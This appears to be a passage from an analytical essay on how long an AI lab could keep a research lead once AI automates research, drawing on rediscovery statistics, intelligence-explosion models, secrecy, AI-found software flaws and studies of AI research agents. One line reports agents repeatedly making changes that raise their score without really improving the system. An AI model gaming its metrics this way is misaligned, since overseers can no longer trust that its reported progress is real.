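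If only the leader speeds up, its number of exclusive insights eventually rises tenfold, from 20 to 200. It reaches about 91 after one year and 134 after two. These figures assume that the rival makes more rediscoveries when the leader has more exclusive insights to find. If the rival's staff can make only ten rediscoveries a year, the gap instead grows by 90 insights every year without limit.

More likely, the leader automates its research first and the rival follows. If the delay is six months, the leader has about 60 exclusive insights by the time the rival automates. Once the rival is also ten times as fast, that number falls to about 23 within another six months. The leader's extra advantage is large but brief, unless it uses the first six months to become faster still.

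### Research that speeds itself up

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers AI systems that can do every part of AI research. The improvements these systems make would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would make further improvements. Diminishing returns would slow this process, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

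Progress speeds up if software efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of research effort. Forethought estimates that language models double in efficiency about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training them and about four for running them. It concludes that efficiency is probably doubling faster than research effort.

Suppose that research effort doubles every year and each doubling of effort yields two doublings of efficiency, so efficiency doubles every six months. If AI systems running on a fixed number of chips then take over the research, every doubling of efficiency also doubles the effort. The first doubling takes six months, the second takes 4.2 and the third takes three. The first ten take about 20 months in total. If a doubling of effort yielded only half a doubling of efficiency, each doubling of efficiency would take twice as long as the one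 before.

If a rival followed the same path three months behind, the leader's software would be about 37% more efficient than the rival's when the rival started. By the leader's tenth doubling, it would be about 32 times as efficient, although the rival would still be only three months behind. Self-accelerating research can therefore make a short lead decisive.

The evidence for acceleration is thin. The six-month figure comes mainly from language models, and the 95% range for the training estimate runs from 5 to 14 months. Forethought cites an analysis of algorithms in general in which nearly half the types studied had hardly become more efficient over several decades. Research effort is also hard to measure, so a moderate error in either growth rate could change the conclusion from acceleration to slowdown.

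### Secrets that AI workers keep

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that even before full automation, American laboratories could be years ahead of Chinese ones if they protected their algorithmic secrets. He thought this lead could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He assumed that algorithms become about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage is about two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage about four.

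He argued that open models were fairly good in 2024 because laboratories had published most of their ideas until a couple of years before. Because the leading laboratories had since stopped publishing, he expected them to pull ahead unless their secrets leaked. He thought a leak was very likely, since thousands of people had access and some of them talked at parties.

He also thought the secrets could be protected, because perhaps only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms manage to keep their secrets, even though people had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage.

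Aschenbrenner's historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and reluctantly agreed not to publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe then made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite wouldn't work in a reactor. His colleagues had no published figure to check it against, and by Aschenbrenner's account this misdirected the German programme. The secrecy mattered because Bothe made a mistake. If he had measured correctly, Germany would have had the same result within months.

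Aschenbrenner discusses theft at length but hardly considers rediscovery, which even perfect security would not prevent.

An AI workforce could make secrets easier to keep. An AI researcher can't take a job with a competitor or discuss its work at a party. The company that owns it can read everything it writes and erase its memory after each task. A small group of people could direct thousands of such workers, so far fewer humans would know anything worth leaking. The company could also lower r by keeping its best model for its own research and selling a weaker one, which would hide from rivals what had become possible.

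Anthropic has already deliberately limited the abilities of its Fable 5 model in frontier AI research, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). If a laboratory sold access to its best AI researcher without such limits, customers could use it to build a competing model without having paid to develop the earlier generations.

But a thief who copies an AI researcher's weights gets the whole research staff, along with whatever it learned in training, whereas a human defector can take only a few ideas. Aschenbrenner feared weight theft more than anything else, because a country that had been far behind could then automate its own research immediately.

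### Limits on the leader's speed

Forethought names two main obstacles to very fast progress. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of model may take months. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, even instant thinking would only double its speed. In the first example, the leader would then find 20 insights a year instead of 100, and its exclusive insights would level off at 40 instead of 200.

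Forethought replies that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less compute, so these delays should shrink too. This is plausible for experiments that work at a small scale. Better algorithms help less when an effect appears only in large models, as with the reinforcement learning formula that DeepSeek first tried on a small model.

A shortage of chips also slows rivals, who have to test a rediscovered idea before relying on it. If the shortage limits everyone to doubling their speed, g and r both double, and the leader keeps its 20 exclusive insights for a year each. Scarce computing power therefore stops a leader from pulling far ahead, but it also protects secrets from fast rivals, and it mostly favours whoever has more chips.

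Diminishing returns more clearly help the follower. The leader has already found the easy improvements and must look for harder ones, while its rival can still find the easy ones. If discoveries become twice as hard for the leader but rediscoveries get no harder for the rival, the leader's stock of exclusive insights will halve.

The main reason to expect short leads is that rivals will have AI researchers of their own. Several companies now have models of similar ability, and they all want to automate research. A leader would need to automate well before the others, or have far more chips, to stay in the third row of the table for long.

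### A few large insights or many small ones

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a small team with a few deep insights might build an AI that improved itself very quickly. He pointed to humans and chimpanzees, whose brains have much the same design but whose abilities differ enormously. Hanson replied that most innovation consists of many small improvements, made by many groups that copy or trade them. He argued that earlier leaps in economic growth, such as those from farming and industry, had not enabled the groups that started them to take over the world.

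The size of insights affects how steady a lead is. If insights arrive at random and a rival finds each one independently, the number that only the leader has follows the Poisson distribution, which Price used for his apples. A leader that finds ten small insights a year and keeps each to itself for two years has 20 on average, and about 97% of the time it has between 11 and 29. If it instead finds one large insight every four years on average, worth 40 small ones, its average advantage is the same, but it has no large insight 61% of the time and two or more 9% of the time.

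If Hanson is right, the leading laboratory should usually be modestly ahead, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, laboratories should usually be about level, and occasionally one will be far ahead by luck.

Language models have benefited from both kinds of insight. Mertens and colleagues attributed most of the progress at the frontier to computing power, which limits how much any single secret could contribute. But Forethought cites an analysis in which individual techniques applied after the main training often improved performance in a particular area as much as a more than fivefold increase in computing power would, and occasionally as much as a roughly hundredfold increase. Training models to reason was a large insight, and rivals matched it within about a year. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore also requires the leader to gain a great deal from its insight before the others catch up.

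Automation would weaken one of Hanson's arguments. Small improvements are spread across many firms partly because no firm can employ most of the researchers. Forethought expects that, soon after full automation, AI researchers could outnumber leading human ones by orders of magnitude. A company that ran most of them could make thousands of small improvements without trading with anyone.

### How alike AI researchers think

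Rivals' AI researchers are more likely to find the leader's insights if they tend to have the same ideas as the leader's AI researchers. *AInstein* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which specialists judged a language model's ideas to be more novel than experts' ideas, though slightly less feasible. The specialists judged each idea individually, but when Si's team had the model write 4,000 ideas on a single topic, only about 200 were distinct.

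Suppose a model can produce only 200 ideas on a topic, all equally likely. A rival that asks it for an idea 200 times has a 63% chance of seeing any particular one, and a rival that asks 1,000 times will almost certainly see it. In practice, some ideas are much rarer than others, and the rival still has to work out which ones are worth an expensive test.

Different models may also resemble each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and reports that individual models repeat themselves and that different models often give strikingly similar answers, sometimes with long passages in the same words. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected that the study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones. They considered this too weak a comparison, since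 two metaphors about time will naturally have more in common than a metaphor and a recipe. Some of the effect survived their reanalysis, but they found that different prompts reliably made the answers more varied, and they left open whether the "hivemind" is real.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave models the work that preceded real papers and compared their proposals with what the human researchers did next. The models' ideas covered a much narrower range and relied heavily on combining existing work. This was true across scientific fields and across models from different developers. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same tendency in product design, where separate sessions with a model give less varied ideas than separate people do.

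What an AI system reads also affects its ideas. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) compared 45,000 ideas from ten models on 15 machine-learning topics. Ideas that a model wrote after reading the same set of papers were 6–18% less diverse than ideas it wrote without any papers. When ideas from different sets of papers were pooled, four of the five methods of choosing papers raised overall diversity by 10–18%. Rivals whose AI researchers all read the same public literature should therefore tend to have similar ideas. A leader whose AI researchers also read years of private results may get ideas that its rivals' systems seldom suggest, which would lengthen its lead.

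Similar first ideas can still lead to different results. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes eight runs of an AI research agent that started from the same point with the same model but got stuck for long stretches at very different scores. Each run tended to settle in what the paper calls an "idea basin" and keep refining one approach, even when other runs had found a better one.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) found something similar when teams of AI agents tried to correct known kinds of bad behaviour in models. In most of the ten runs, the agents settled on a single mechanism partway through, though on three problems they kept exploring to the end. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) offers an explanation. Agents keep making the few kinds of change that reliably raise their score, even when those changes don't really improve the system.

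A laboratory with enough chips can overcome much of this variation by making many runs. If one run in eight reaches the best approach, a rival that makes eight independent runs has a 66% chance of finding it, and one that makes 30 has a 98% chance. The variation therefore protects a secret mainly from rivals that can make only a few runs.

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, the MIT researchers Fu, Liu and Tegmark trained many small neural networks on the same physics problems, changing only the random initial weights. On simple systems such as a pendulum, some networks learned a Hamiltonian description, which is based on total energy, and others learned a Lagrangian one, which uses the difference between kinetic and potential energy. Both give the same predictions, so they are functionally equivalent, as Newton's and Leibniz's versions of calculus are. On harder problems the Hamiltonian networks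 began to fail, and nearly all the networks that succeeded were Lagrangian.

These networks were far simpler than language models, and the physics problems had right answers. Still, the result suggests that AI researchers will differ most when evidence is scarce and many approaches work equally well, in which case a rival doesn't need to find the same one. When only one approach works, more data should lead both sides to it.

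### Software flaws found by many AI users

Evidence of rediscovery outside the laboratory now comes from software security. In April, the Linux maintainer Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to fix it. He was replying to Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat, who had seen the same thing among independent groups that used language models. In May, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing program Samba, added that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once.

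Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" on the project's security list. He told people who find bugs with AI that "the chances are somebody else found it too", as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). The project's documentation on *security bugs* now requires anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day.

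Rediscovery looks much faster than before. In 2017, the higher of the two main estimates was that 15–20% of flaws were rediscovered within a year. Bagnall doesn't give a time period, but if a third of flaws were rediscovered within three months, about 80% would be rediscovered within a year at that rate.

That comparison probably exaggerates the change. Thousands of people had just started using similar tools on the same code, so part of the surge may end once they have found the flaws those tools can detect.

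Controlled tests suggest that repeated scans find easy flaws more consistently than hard ones. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a study by a company that sells security tools, ran identical scans five times with each model. Of the flaws that a model found and the company's conventional scanner also reported, 85% appeared in all five scans. Of the models' other reports, only 14% appeared in all five and about half appeared just once. Many of these other reports may have been false alarms, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

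*HoF-Bench* (2026) used real flaws that AI systems had already discovered. Other models could find most of them again, but no single scan found them all. Four scans found about 12 to 20 more flaws than one, and dividing the scans among different models worked even better, because the models didn't all miss the same flaws.

A gap in ability can make rediscovery much harder. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether three models could find six flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos when told which file to search. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. The study can't separate Mythos's ability from how much searching Anthropic did with it, but a rival with a weaker model would still have missed most of the flaws.

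A laboratory that finds insights with a method its rivals don't use could also keep some of them to itself for a long time. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared an AI system with a fuzzer, which generates huge numbers of test programs to see what breaks. Google uses both to find flaws in the part of its Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Over six months the AI system found 45 flaws and the fuzzer 37, with an overlap of 25%. Groß thinks that figure is too low, and dedicated experiments put the overlap nearer 60%. Either way, many of the flaws were within reach of only one method.

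Like the mathematicians working on open problems, all these users had the same target and could often check a result quickly. This is less true of AI laboratories, so the Linux reports are closer to an upper limit on how fast AI systems will rediscover a training method than to a forecast.

### AI agents on machine-learning research

In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) tested the question more directly, on machine-learning research itself. They took 19 successive records from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. For each record, they gave AI agents the program behind the previous one and asked them to reproduce the improvement, sometimes with hints as detailed as a description of the method. The best models of the time struggled even with the hints.

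That result is out of date. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which agents beat the human baseline in the same contest. Agents now do well at tasks with a score they can improve by trial and error, and much work on AI efficiency is like that.

Open-ended questions are harder for AI agents. Kirgis and colleagues took the main questions from two then-unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a model's data have changed. For each question, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors graded the results on a scale from one to six, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

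The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, which is the most interesting finding for rediscovery. The agents then tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too soon and wrote up the failures. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never seriously changed direction in the remaining 110 hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, though it ran out of money in about two days.

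The agents therefore had the right kinds of ideas but did not make the discoveries. If a rival's AI researchers think of the leader's idea on the first day but discard it after a weak experiment, the leader's secret is safe for now. The overlap between such systems' first ideas overstates how quickly they will rediscover each other's insights.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI research will soon run away. But the authors told the agents which question to answer, an advantage a rival wouldn't have. Newer models may do better, and a superintelligence would do so by definition. The study is evidence about leads in the next few years, before research is fully automated.

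### Ideas for which rivals lack the prerequisites

One could object that all the historical cases are irrelevant to superintelligence. Newton and Leibniz had read much of the same mathematics, and rival states had the same nuclear physics. A superintelligence that had worked in secret for a year might find ideas that depend on a long series of earlier results known only to its owner. Rivals couldn't even look for such an idea until they had those earlier results too.

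A long chain of secrets lasts much longer than a single one. Suppose rivals also have fast AI researchers, with an r of 5, so they rediscover a typical insight in ten weeks and have a 99% chance of finding any one insight within a year. If an idea depends on nine earlier secrets that they must find in order, they need two years on average to reach it, and their chance of doing so within a year is about 3%. Soviet mathematicians built up similar chains of insights in the areas where Kolmogorov's school had worked for decades and few Americans had followed.

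A system can have the prerequisites for a discovery and still fail to make it. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) suppressed language models' memory of a well-known algorithm and then asked the models to reinvent it. The models kept most of their other knowledge but failed on nearly half the algorithms, and those they did reinvent tended to be simple. Some of the successes may have depended on leftover memories, since preventing unaltered models from writing an algorithm's name reduced their success rate by 19–39%.

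These results support the view that rivals would take longest to rediscover difficult ideas. But the comparison with a superintelligence is loose, because a rival with its own superintelligence would be much better at inventing algorithms than the models tested.

The objection is also weaker when the leader first automates its research. Its rivals then have nearly the same public knowledge and probably similar models, so past multiple discoveries are still a reasonable guide. The leader has to stay ahead long enough to build a chain of secret discoveries, and a rival that automates soon afterwards can start its own. The rival doesn't need to repeat the leader's steps, just as the Soviet physicists could reach a two-stage bomb from their own single-stage design.

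If an idea is too difficult for a rival's best model, r is close to zero until the rival gets a better model. The history of multiple discovery can't show how long that will take, because it depends on how soon the rival can build or steal an AI researcher comparable to the leader's. That in turn depends on chips and security as well as insight.
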